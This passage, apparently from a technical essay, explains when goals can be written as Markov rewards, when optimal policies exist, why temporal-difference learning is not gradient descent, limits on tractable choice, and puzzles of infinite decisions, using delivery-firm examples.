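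To keep to the best plan, the person has to remember how much the discounts have already reduced the value of each goal. After one day, play counts for 0.5 of its original value and work for 0.9. Another day of play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so work is the better choice from the second day on. Pitis's general solution stores one such number for each goal.

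Pitis also proves that the problem extends beyond this example. Suppose an overall ranking rates two options equally whenever every separate goal does, and every goal affects the overall ranking. If the overall ranking and the separate goals all have Markov rewards, those rewards must all use the same discount.

### Worst cases, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies. Reproducing a full ranking is much harder than making one policy optimal, which we can do by rewarding only the actions that policy takes. But engineers rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so they also need the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

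Suppose a firm delivers parcels to two districts and judges a policy by the smaller of the two districts' expected numbers of parcels. With ten parcels to send, always choosing north or always choosing south scores 0, but tossing a coin for each parcel scores 5. Under any Markov reward that gives one fixed amount for each northern parcel and another for each southern one, the coin policy's expected total is the average of the other two policies' totals, so it can't be higher than both.

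Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can combine several rewards into one ranking of policies, then some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. Apart from degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore can't represent maximising the worst result, following strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximising one reward once another reaches a minimum.

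Limits on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose the firm wants the shortest average journey with an average toll of at most €6. Route A (30 minutes, €4) is acceptable and route B (20 minutes, €9) isn't, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose each route is mixed half and half with a free 40-minute road. The mixture with B averages 30 minutes and €4.50, while the mixture with A averages 35 minutes and €2. Both are acceptable, so the firm now prefers the faster mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can violate continuity too. If the firm can choose any mixture of the three roads, its best policy is to take A 60% of the time and B 40%, but no expected total of rewards can make that policy uniquely optimal.

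Markov rewards also have trouble expressing risk aversion. Suppose a firm's utility is the square root of the number of parcels it delivers, so the first parcel adds 1 and the second adds only 0.41. The reward for each parcel then has to depend on how many came before it. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount is at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all infinite histories the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive affine transformation. This rules out a curve such as a square root, unless the environment makes enough histories impossible. For example, if the program never returns to an earlier state, its current state can contain information about the past.

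Memory solves only part of the problem when a goal penalises variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a program first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of 1 every time. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but the program can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. Bowling and colleagues suggest adding that memory to the state. A reward can then make this policy optimal. However, the full ranking still violates independence, as the mean-minus-variance score for money does, so no expected total of rewards reproduces that ranking.

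Other goals concern what the program could do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is "you should always be able to return to the start". A program can obey this without ever going back. In a particular city, the firm could write an ordinary reward that penalises entering any street from which a van can't get back to the depot. But if a one-way bridge later opened to two-way traffic, that reward would wrongly penalise crossing it. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task has an equivalent Markov reward in each environment, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment.

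Engineers can specify goals in other ways, such as logical formulas about histories or rewards that change as a small machine tracks progress through a task. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of these in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They find that the most expressive methods are probably too hard to optimise in general, and that several of the more practical ones can each express tasks that the others can't.

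### A complete ranking with no optimal policy

If a goal can't be written as a reward, we might try to use the program's ranking directly. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* studies this for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the program ranks lotteries over complete histories. A policy is optimal if, after any history that some policy could produce, following the optimal policy from then on gives a lottery at least as good as following any other policy would.

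A complete ranking isn't enough to guarantee that such a policy exists. In a version of the paper's counterexample, the program sends one van by A or B, receives a green or red traffic report with equal probability, and then sends another van by A or B. The firm scores lotteries over complete days as follows:

- If the lottery makes it certain that the day began with A and a green report, the score is the expected number of trips by B.
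- Otherwise, the score is minus the expected number of trips by B.

Every lottery has a score, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Score at the start | Score after A and a green report |
|---|---|---|
| Send both vans by A | 0 | 0 |
| Send the first by A, and the second by B only if the report is green | −0.5 | 1 |

At the start, no policy can guarantee a green report, so trips by B count against the program, and its best plan is never to use B. But once it has sent a van by A and received a green report, trips by B count in its favour, so it prefers to send the next van by B. A policy that is optimal at the start is therefore not optimal after this history.

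The program could commit to its original plan, but it would later have to act against its preferences. The ranking has a utility function, and a best plan exists at the start of the day, but no policy is optimal throughout the day.

### A condition that guarantees one

The paper solves this by adding a condition on mixtures. If X is at least as good as Y, then a mixture of X and Z must be at least as good as a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions. The paper calls this condition *consistency*. The firm's ranking in the counterexample violates it, even though the ranking comes from a score and so doesn't contradict itself in the ordinary sense.

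For example, let X be the day "A, green, B", which scores 1, let Y be "A, green, A", which scores 0, and let Z be "A, red, A". An even chance of X or Z scores −0.5, and an even chance of Y or Z scores 0, so mixing each with Z reverses the order of X and Y.

Independence also requires the converse, that if the X mixture is at least as good as the Y mixture, then X is at least as good as Y. The paper's condition doesn't require this, so mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie, though it can't reverse one.

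With a complete ranking, this weaker condition guarantees a deterministic optimal policy. The proof works backwards from the end of the day:

1. For every history that leads up to the last dispatch, pick the action with the best resulting lottery. One exists because there are finitely many actions and the ranking is complete.
2. Go back one dispatch. After each possible traffic report, the program now has a continuation at least as good as any other. Each action mixes these continuations according to the chances of the reports, and by the condition on mixtures, replacing any of them with another continuation can't make the mixture better.
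3. Pick the best action given those continuations, and repeat until the start of the day.

Tossing a coin between actions is another mixture, so it can't do better than the best action.

By the same reasoning, a policy is optimal if, after every history, no single action followed by a return to the policy would lead to a better lottery. When the goal is a total of rewards, this condition becomes the Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning algorithms use to calculate the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of what follows.

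A program with limited memory may still be unable to follow an optimal policy. The paper shows that it can follow one exactly when, for any group of possible histories of the same length that it can't tell apart, at least one action is optimal after all of them. In the two-village example, a program that forgets the morning road fails this test, because the only optimal evening road is the one not taken that morning. It could plan to take A in the morning and B in the evening, which would give a perfect day. But that plan isn't optimal after a morning trip by B, and the definition covers that history too.

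### Optimal policies without a reward

Some goals satisfy the one-directional condition, but no reward can represent them, even one that depends on the whole history. Suppose a firm considers any chance of a crash unacceptable. It scores a lottery by the expected number of parcels delivered promptly if there is no chance of a crash, and by −eᵖ if a crash has probability p above zero. Safe lotteries score at least 0 and risky ones score below −1, so the firm prefers every safe lottery to every risky one, and prefers less risk to more.

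Delivering ten parcels for certain is better than delivering four. But if we mix each with a 10% chance of a crash, both score −e^0.1, or about −1.11. This violates independence, so the goal has no expected utility function and no reward. Mixing never reverses a preference, however, so an optimal policy exists. If the program can't avoid all risk, it will make the risk as small as possible, regardless of how many parcels it delivers. In the paper's general formula, eᵖ is multiplied by a constant β, which can't be positive because a higher risk would then raise the score.

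Another example is the firm that ranks lotteries by the chance of avoiding a crash and uses punctuality only to break ties. Its ranking satisfies independence but not continuity, so there is an optimal policy but no reward that represents the ranking.

In a given environment, a reward copied from either firm's optimal policy would make that policy optimal, but it wouldn't rank the other policies as the firm does.

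Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show what replaces an ordinary reward when we drop continuity and assume that the past never changes which future is better. Each step has a list of rewards in order of priority, and the utility of a history is a list too. The recursion is almost the same:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + Γ(t) × u(h).

Here Γ(t) is a table of numbers instead of a single discount. It lets higher priorities affect the totals for lower ones, but not the other way round.

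If the program has one kind of disaster to avoid and an ordinary reward for everything else, two numbers are enough. Suppose the rest of the day has a 10% chance of a crash and an expected reward of 5, counting a crash as 0. Its utility is (−0.1, 5). If a safe trip with a reward of 3 comes first, and there is no discount, the utility becomes

(−0.1, 0.9 × 3 + 5) = (−0.1, 7.7).

All days that end in a crash are equally bad, whatever happened before, so the trip's reward counts only 90% of the time. The program compares the first numbers of two plans, and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal.

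Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in finite environments, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. When a goal sets limits on averages, such a policy may not exist, and the program may have to choose at random. The proof assumes that every priority has a discount below 1, but the chance of a crash in the recursion above doesn't meet this condition. If the number of steps is fixed, the backwards argument still gives an optimal policy.

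An ordinary reward may be enough if the firm knows the environment. Suppose the expected reward for a day, before any crash penalty, is always between 0 and 10, and any two deterministic policies with different crash risks differ by at least one percentage point. Subtracting 1,001 for a crash then ranks those policies in the same order as the two-number utility, because each extra percentage point of risk lowers the expected reward by 10.01, more than the 10 points a policy could gain elsewhere. In a city where policies can differ by a tenth of a percentage point, that penalty could be too small.

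## Are there sound algorithms that maximise no objective?

Many useful programs contain no utility function, ranking or reward. Some run through a list of questions, and others adjust an estimate until it is self-consistent. Such programs can work reliably even if their authors never thought of them as maximising anything, although some of them do turn out to be maximisers.

### Choosing by checklist

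Suppose a driver picks a route by asking whether it avoids the school, then whether it is toll-free, then whether it takes less than half an hour. After each question, the driver drops the routes that fail, unless that would leave none. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd call such rules "fast and frugal" and contrast them with the "demonic rationality" of maximising utility.

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, prove that anyone who chooses by such a checklist does maximise a utility function. To find one, write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and read the answers as a binary number:

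| Route | Avoids the school | Toll-free | Under 30 minutes | Binary number | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | No | Yes | 101 | 5 |
| Q | Yes | No | No | 100 | 4 |
| R | No | Yes | Yes | 011 | 3 |
| S | No | No | Yes | 001 | 1 |

The first question leaves P and Q. Neither is toll-free, so both stay in after the second question, and the third leaves P, which has the highest utility. If P is closed, the driver takes Q, although R has more yeses, because a yes to the first question is worth 4 and the other two together are worth at most 3. Each question outweighs all the later ones combined, so the route left at the end has the highest utility.

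A checklist can also be infinitely long, provided it settles each choice after finitely many questions. Reading the answers as binary digits can then give two different sequences of answers the same number, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal. Reading each no as 0 and each yes as 2 in base three gives them different numbers, so every such checklist still has a utility function. The lexicographic rule on all pairs of real numbers has no utility function, so no such checklist can apply it.

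Any ranking with finitely many levels also has a checklist, and usually a short one. For eight routes ranked from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), three questions are enough:

1. Is the route's rank 5, 6, 7 or 8?
2. Is it 3, 4, 7 or 8?
3. Is it 2, 4, 6 or 8?

Each question halves the range that could contain the best open route, so twenty questions can distinguish 2²⁰ levels, which is more than a million. But the shortest list of questions may be hard to use, because a question such as "is its rank 3, 4, 7 or 8?" may not match any property that a driver would recognise.

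### Looking for a fixed point

A checklist tests each option by its own properties. Other rules compare an option with what would happen if the chooser picked it. In an example from *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015), three judges vote for contestant A or B, and the majority wins. One judge doesn't mind who wins, but wants to have voted for the winner. Let p(x) be the winner if this judge votes for x. The judge looks for a fixed point of p, a vote x with p(x) = x.

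If the other two judges both vote for A, then A wins however this judge votes, and this judge votes for A. A score that depends only on who wins can't explain that choice, because both of this judge's possible votes would get the same score.

The paper describes such rules with *selection functions*. A selection function takes the whole function p, from choices to outcomes, and returns the acceptable choices. The usual argmax is a selection function, since it takes a function that gives each choice a number and returns the choices with the highest number. The judge's rule is another:

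ε(p) = the set of all x for which p(x) = x.

We can still describe the judge as a maximiser if we score each pair of vote and winner 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. If no vote would match the winner, all votes tie. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* accepts this, but points out that we then have to work out the result of each vote before we can score it. The fixed-point description also shows what the judge has in common with two friends who each want to eat wherever the other does. The claim that the judge maximises this score can still be tested, because the same score has to fit every situation. It would be false of a judge who voted for B when the other two had voted for A.

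Some sound rules don't fit any fixed score, because they can rank the same two options differently depending on what else is available. Suppose a program reads three thermometers and uses the middle reading, so that one broken thermometer can't do much harm. It picks 20 from the readings 18, 20 and 35, but 18 from the readings 5, 18 and 20. If the same two thermometers show 18 and 20 both times, a fixed score would have to rank 20 above 18 in the first case and below it in the second. The program does minimise the total distance from the chosen reading to all three readings, but that total depends on the whole set.

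A forecast that affects its own accuracy also requires a fixed point. Suppose some drivers avoid route B when the firm publishes a travel time of x minutes for it, so that the trip takes 45 − x/2 minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes would be accurate. A program that picked the forecast to minimise travel time would instead publish the highest number that drivers would believe.

The firm can find the accurate forecast by publishing each day's travel time as the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 20, the next three are 35, 27.5 and 31.25, and the error halves each day. The program never calculates this error, because that would require already having the accurate forecast.

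### Learning from its own predictions

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, also adjusts estimates to agree with other estimates. It estimates the value of each state, meaning the expected total of discounted rewards from there on. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes its estimate V(s) to

V(s) + α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where γ is the discount and α is a small step size. If V(north) is 3, V(east) is 2, and a trip from north to east earns €1, then with γ = 0.5 the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With α = 0.1, the estimate for north falls from 3 to 2.9.

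Etienne Barnard showed in 1993 that the expected update, despite its resemblance to gradient descent, is not in general the gradient of any function. Gradient descent reduces a function by repeatedly moving in the direction in which it falls most steeply.

For example, suppose a van always goes from north to east, from east to south and from south to north, and every trip earns €1. Each depot's true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Let n, e and s be the three estimates. If the program updates each of them equally often, the expected changes are proportional to

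- 1 + 0.5e − n for north;
- 1 + 0.5s − e for east;
- 1 + 0.5n − s for south.

Suppose these were the slopes of some function f. The slope in the n direction would rise by 0.5 for each unit of e, but the slope in the e direction wouldn't depend on n. These two rates are equal for any smooth function, so f can't exist. We can also see this by moving (n, e) round a square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then (1, 1), then (0, 1) and back. If we add up the slopes along the way, f ends 0.5 lower than it started, even though we have returned to the same point.

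If the van instead tossed a fair coin at each depot to decide which way to go round, the two rates would be equal for every pair of depots, and the update would be a gradient. So whether the same code follows a gradient can depend on the city it runs in.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why the method works even when it doesn't follow a gradient. They define a function that combines the squared errors of the estimates with the squared differences between the errors of successive states. Suppose the estimate for north is 3 and the other two are correct. Here is the expected update, with a gradient step on their function scaled to match:

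| Method | Change in n | Change in e | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Gradient descent | −1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The only change needed is to lower n, and both methods lower it equally. They differ only in how they disturb the other estimates. Liu and Olshevsky prove that the expected temporal-difference update always moves as far in the direction of the final answer as a gradient step would. Proofs that gradient descent converges therefore need few changes to cover temporal-difference learning.

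*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) offers another interpretation, in which each update reduces the squared gap between V(s) and a target that the program treats as fixed. The target then moves, so each step has an objective, but it changes from step to step. Engineers could instead account for the target's movement when computing the gradient of the squared gap, but they would need two independent samples of what happens after the same state to estimate that gradient without bias.

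When the values are stored in a table and the discount is below 1, the estimates can settle at only one point. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) explains that the expected update is zero only when the estimates solve the Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution. For large problems, engineers usually replace the table with a weighted sum of features. The method still converges if no feature is redundant, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the program visits each state as often as the policy it is evaluating would.

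Without the last condition, the estimates can move away from the correct values. Suppose a program estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so w should be 0. If the program only updates after trips from the first state to the second, w changes by α × (2γw − w). With γ = 0.9 this is 0.8αw, so a nonzero w moves further from 0 at every step. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (Karmakar, 2020) uses this example to test a corrected version of the algorithm.

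### Does something always fall?

One reply is that any process that converges must reduce something, such as its distance from its endpoint. This is true of temporal-difference learning. *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) shows that the expected update always points in a direction that reduces the squared distance to the final weights.

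However, this doesn't give us a unique objective. In the three-depot example, small expected updates reduce both the sum of the squared errors and the largest error, but these measures can rank estimates differently. Errors of 1.5, 0 and 0 have a lower sum of squares than errors of 1, 1 and 1 (2.25 against 3), but a higher maximum. Both measures fall, so we can't tell from that which one the program is minimising, if either. The program also can't calculate either measure, because it doesn't know the true values.

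Charles Conley proved in 1978 how far the reply extends. The theorem covers any process that runs continuously in time on a compact space, such as a closed and bounded region. It uses the idea of a chain-recurrent point. A point is chain-recurrent if you can return to it by following the process for as long as you like, making a jump as small as you like, and repeating this finitely many times. By Conley's theorem, there is always a continuous function that

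- falls along every path outside the set of chain-recurrent points;
- stays constant on each group of chain-recurrent points that can reach each other in this way.

For the three depots, the only chain-recurrent point is the correct answer, so the function falls everywhere else. But a process that cycles may not reduce any function. Suppose one program changes x to increase x × y, while another changes y to reduce x × y. If each follows its own gradient, x changes at rate y and y changes at rate −x, so the pair circles (0, 0) forever. Every point is chain-recurrent, and Conley's theorem provides only a constant function. The two programs together don't minimise anything, even though each follows a gradient.

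The firm may also want an algorithm to cycle. A dispatcher that serves north, east and south in turn treats all three depots fairly. No function of the current depot can fall at every step, because the dispatcher keeps returning to the same depots. We can describe the dispatcher as maximising fairness only if we score the history of dispatches.

Real learning also involves noise. Karmakar sets out a standard result for noisy updates whose steps shrink at a suitable rate. If the estimates stay bounded, they approach a set in which the noise-free process can move from any point to any other through small jumps. That set may be a single point or a cycle. To rule out cycles, we need a function that falls everywhere except at the points we want to reach.

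### Utilities that are easy to maximise

Maximising a known objective can also take too long. A firm choosing which parcels to load under a weight limit faces the knapsack problem, and nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly. Shoppers who buy whole items on a budget face much the same problem, which seems to count against the idea that they maximise utility.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, prove that purchase data can't support this objection. If any utility function explains a set of purchases, so does one that a computer can maximise quickly. For goods that come in any quantity, this follows from Afriat's theorem. It constructs a utility function that is the minimum of a finite number of linear functions, so finding the best affordable bundle is a linear programming problem. The shopper's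 real preferences may still be hard to satisfy, but a finite record of purchases can't show that they are.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, finds much stronger limits by considering a rule that chooses from every possible menu. The rule is tractable if a program can apply it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. No single menu can make a rule intractable, because a program could store the answer for that menu.

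Suppose a firm sends copies of an urgent document in 50 vans and needs at least one to arrive. Each van can take one of two routes, and each route is open in some kinds of weather and closed in others. A hundred short lists of the weather in which each route is open describe the whole problem, but there are 2⁵⁰ plans, or about 10¹⁵. Finding the plan most likely to succeed is a version of maximum satisfiability. A quick method that worked in every case would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false, though this is unproven.

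Camara shows that this difficulty is typical. Suppose that P ≠ NP and that the chooser treats the separate results as interchangeable, as an investor treats income from different shares. Then maximising expected utility is tractable only if the utility of the whole is a sum of separate utilities:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

Such a chooser can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call choice bracketing. An investor who chooses this way and cares only about total income must be indifferent to risk, because a curved function of total income cannot be written as a sum with a separate term for each decision.

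If the results aren't interchangeable, some decisions can be connected. In one of Camara's examples, a consumer's need for sunscreen and winter coats depends on where they live. For each possible location, they can plan the two purchases separately, and then choose the location. The more general theorem limits how densely the decisions can be connected and relies on a stronger unproved assumption.

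### When it pays to look irrational

Bracketing can give very poor results if the chooser's real objective isn't a sum. Suppose 100 vans carry one parcel each, and the firm wants to maximise the average square root of the number that arrive. There are 101 kinds of weather, almost equally likely. Each van can take either the motorway, which is open only in the likeliest kind, or its own lane, which is open only in one of the other kinds, a different one for each van.

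| Method | Result | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise each van's chance separately | All 100 arrive in one kind of weather | 10/101, or about 0.10 |
| Choose for one van at a time, allowing for earlier choices | One arrives in each of 100 kinds of weather | 100/101, or about 0.99 |

The second method is greedy and sends the first van by the motorway. Sending a second parcel that way would raise the square root by only 0.41, while using the second van's own lane adds 1 in new weather, so the second van and all later ones take their own lanes.

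Camara proves that the greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible value for this kind of objective. The proof is short for the urgent document. If the best plan succeeds in some weather where the greedy plan fails, the greedy method could have covered that weather when it chose a route for one of the vans, but it chose a route that added at least as much probability. Summed over all the vans, the probability it missed is no more than the probability it covered.

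By contrast, no tractable rule that maximises expected utility can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value as the number of decisions, n, grows, again under an unproved assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. For the square root, the guaranteed fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A chooser with limited computing power may therefore be unable both to do well and to look like an expected utility maximiser.

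The greedy method's choices still maximise a list of expected utilities in order of priority, so they violate only continuity. But Camara also describes a program that works out both the greedy choice and the bracketed choice, then keeps whichever has the higher expected value on the real objective. It never does worse than either, but no fixed ranking fits its choices, because the method it follows changes with the menu. This program is the reverse of the lookup table that matches an optimiser's output without searching. It uses an objective to compare options, but its choices don't maximise that objective or any other fixed utility of the results.

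We might object that hard cases are rare, so a sensible program could solve most menus exactly and use a default for the rest. Camara agrees in *Tractable Choice* that this may be reasonable, but replies that such a program isn't an expected utility maximiser, because a maximiser would have to choose the best option every time.

### Counting the cost of computation

We can restore maximisation by including the cost of computing in the objective. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass model a chooser as picking a program to run, with a utility that depends on both the result and the resources the program uses. Here are three programs the delivery firm could run before each trip:

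| Program | Average minutes lost on the road | Minutes spent computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's route | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Compare the three main roads | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Search the whole map | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Comparing the main roads is the best choice, even though it often misses the fastest route. But the costs have to be measurable, because if we could choose them freely, we could make any program optimal, as with Dewey's utility function.

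Reducing players' payoffs for the computation they use can also remove a game's equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each player's best strategy is to choose at random. Halpern and Pass show that if the reduction is larger for randomising than for making a fixed choice, the game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed choice is then better than randomising, but if both players make fixed choices, at least one can do better by switching.

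In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian instead judged a program by how well things turn out when it runs on a particular machine in a particular environment, where time passes while it computes, with no separate penalty for computation. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that fits on the machine would do better on average. A machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be bounded optimal. That program may use a checklist or a greedy rule, just as the absent-minded driver does best by tossing a coin.

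Since exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it matches the best program on all sufficiently hard problems. This can be practical even when the program doesn't know its deadline. Suppose it has a good method for every fixed time limit, and runs the methods for 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on in turn, keeping the best answer so far. When time runs out, it has always finished a method whose limit was at least a quarter of the total time. If longer limits never give worse answers, then on a machine four times as fast it would do at least as well as a program that knew the deadline.

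Both approaches face a regress. The firm had to test the three programs to fill in the table, and the tests took time. Working out whether to run those tests also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out. Each new calculation takes time that the previous one left out.

The regress doesn't undermine the claim that a program is bounded optimal. The claim can be true even if nobody has checked it, because it depends only on the program, the machine and the environment. The regress also matters less when a designer does the work in advance. An hour of testing adds only 0.36 seconds per trip if the firm uses the result for 10,000 trips.

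But the regress does cast doubt on the claim that the firm chose its program by optimising. The firm compared only three of an enormous number of programs and stopped looking without having calculated that this was the best time to stop.

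## What counts as success when no option is best?

The firm that stopped after comparing three programs could be sure that a best program existed, because its machine can hold only finitely many. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has an optimum. If you start with any option and keep moving to a better one, transitivity stops you from returning to an option you have left, so you eventually run out of moves. Your last option is then at least as good as all the others. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) cites Sen's result that a weaker condition than transitivity is enough. If preferences compare every pair of options, every finite set of options has an optimum exactly when no strict preferences form a cycle.

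With infinitely many options, a complete ranking doesn't guarantee a best one. Suppose a van starts loading at 11:00 and earns €1 for each minute it loads, but earns nothing unless it leaves the depot before noon to catch a ferry. Leaving at 11:59 earns €59, and leaving half a minute later earns €59.50. For every departure time before noon, there is a later one that earns more, but leaving at noon earns nothing. If the ferry also took a van that left at exactly noon, noon would be the optimum.

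The extreme value theorem is the usual guarantee that an infinite set of options has a best one. By this theorem, a continuous utility function on a compact set has a maximum. The proof uses the *supremum*, the smallest number that no option's utility exceeds, and a sequence of options whose utilities approach it. Because the set is compact, a subsequence of these options converges to an option in the set. By continuity, that option's utility equals the supremum. The last step fails in the ferry example because the earnings drop from almost €60 to nothing when the departure time reaches noon.

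*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, a LessWrong post, concludes that anyone who assumes a perfectly rational agent has to prove that the problem allows one. The proof is easy when there are finitely many options with finite utilities, but a problem with infinitely many options may not allow such an agent.

### Improvement without end

The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal with a bottle of wine that keeps improving. In the version retold in *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz, 1992), the wine improves so fast that it is always worth waiting one more day, so no day is the best one to drink it. But someone who waits whenever waiting is better never drinks it, which is worse than drinking it on any day. Similarly, a delivery program that keeps searching for as long as another second would improve its route never sends the van.

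If waiting is risky, there can be a best option again. Suppose the wine is worth n after n days, and there is a 1% chance each night that the bottle breaks. Planning to drink it on day n is then worth n × 0.99ⁿ on average, which is highest on days 99 and 100, at about 36.6. But if the wine's value grows by 2% a day, the average still grows by about 1% a day after allowing for breakages, so no day is best.

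Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which the ruinous outcome is easier to reach. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, though she keeps the apple. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. We can represent her preferences by giving the Garden a utility of 10 and the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

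| Pieces Eve takes | Does she stay? | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 10 |
| The first | Yes | 10.5 |
| The first two | Yes | 10.75 |
| The first ten | Yes | 10.999 |
| All of them | No | 1 |

Satan tells her to think about one piece at a time. If she takes finitely many other pieces, she can add the first piece and still stay in the Garden, with more apple. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and taking the first piece still gets her more apple. So taking it is better whatever else she does. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, but if she follows it for all of them, she loses the Garden.

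The reasoning is sound for finitely many pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues compare it with choosing clothes for a party, where one pair of green trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of shirt and shoes. With finitely many outfits, there is a best one, and it must include the green trousers, because swapping them into any outfit with different trousers would improve it. This argument requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces. So even if taking a piece is better whatever else she does, it doesn't follow that she should take it.

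Bets can have the same structure. In another of their examples, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers these bets in advance, with no limit on their number:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | – | – | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | – | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | – | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | – | – | −$22 | $0.0625 |

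Bet 4 also pays $45 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and bet 1 loses $1 if tails never comes. Every bet has a positive average gain, and the first n bets together gain 2 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars on average. But anyone who takes all of them loses exactly $1, however the coin lands, because each win comes with a loss $1 larger on the next bet.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve can be money-pumped although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences. A trader could sell her the pieces one by one, faster and faster, charging half of what each is worth to her. After an hour she has every piece but has lost the Garden, and she would gladly pay to hand everything back and start again. Eve's ranking is complete and transitive and has a utility function, but these properties don't protect her from an infinite series of trades.

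### Binding oneself to a plan

If Eve could bind herself at the start to taking only the first million pieces, she would keep the Garden and get almost all of the apple. She would still have no best plan, since taking a million and one pieces would be better.

Suppose instead that she decides about the pieces one after another, faster and faster, and can't bind herself to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that what she should do depends on how she expects each choice to affect the later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, she should take the piece, and the same reasoning applies to every other piece. They accept that a perfectly rational Eve would then lose the Garden.

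Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so recommending piece 37 can only help Eve. The adviser might reason that the others probably think alike, so refusing would be good evidence that they refuse too. Under evidential decision theory, that is a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues follow causal decision theory, under which only the effects of a choice matter.

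A resolution that is merely very firm doesn't help. Suppose Eve resolves to stop after a million pieces but has a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independently of the others. Over infinitely many pieces, she gives in infinitely often with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that such agents do badly because they cannot bind themselves, and that neither their rationality nor their decision theory is at fault. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this defence because it also has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. The dispute matters less for algorithms, because an engineer who installs the rule "take the first million pieces, then refuse" has chosen the whole plan at once, and the program will follow it. The engineer still has to decide where the program should stop.

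### How close is close enough?

One answer is to accept any option within a fixed margin of the supremum. Eve's supremum is 11, and the first ten pieces bring her within a thousandth of it. The first ten bets on the coin bring a gambler within a tenth of a cent of $2. The choice of margin is somewhat arbitrary, since a stricter one is always available, but each margin gives a definite test that some options pass.

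The test only makes sense if differences in utility are meaningful. If all we know is that later days are better for drinking the wine, we can represent the ranking by giving day n a utility of either 1 − 1/n or n. Day 100 is 0.01 below the supremum of 1 on the first scale, but the second scale has no finite supremum. Expected utility avoids this ambiguity because we can only change its zero point and unit, and neither change can make a bounded utility unbounded.

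When utility is unbounded, no option comes within a finite margin of the supremum. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine God offering you any finite lifespan you choose. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, a million years is no closer to the supremum than one year, because both fall infinitely short. They suggest that we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices, so that choosing two years is better than choosing one. We could still set a threshold, such as a thousand years, but the utility function would give no reason to choose it over any other.

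One response is to require that utility be bounded. Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms already imply this, so anyone who satisfies them has a finite supremum to aim at. Arntzenius and colleagues prefer not to add this requirement just to escape these puzzles, because some unbounded preferences seem coherent.

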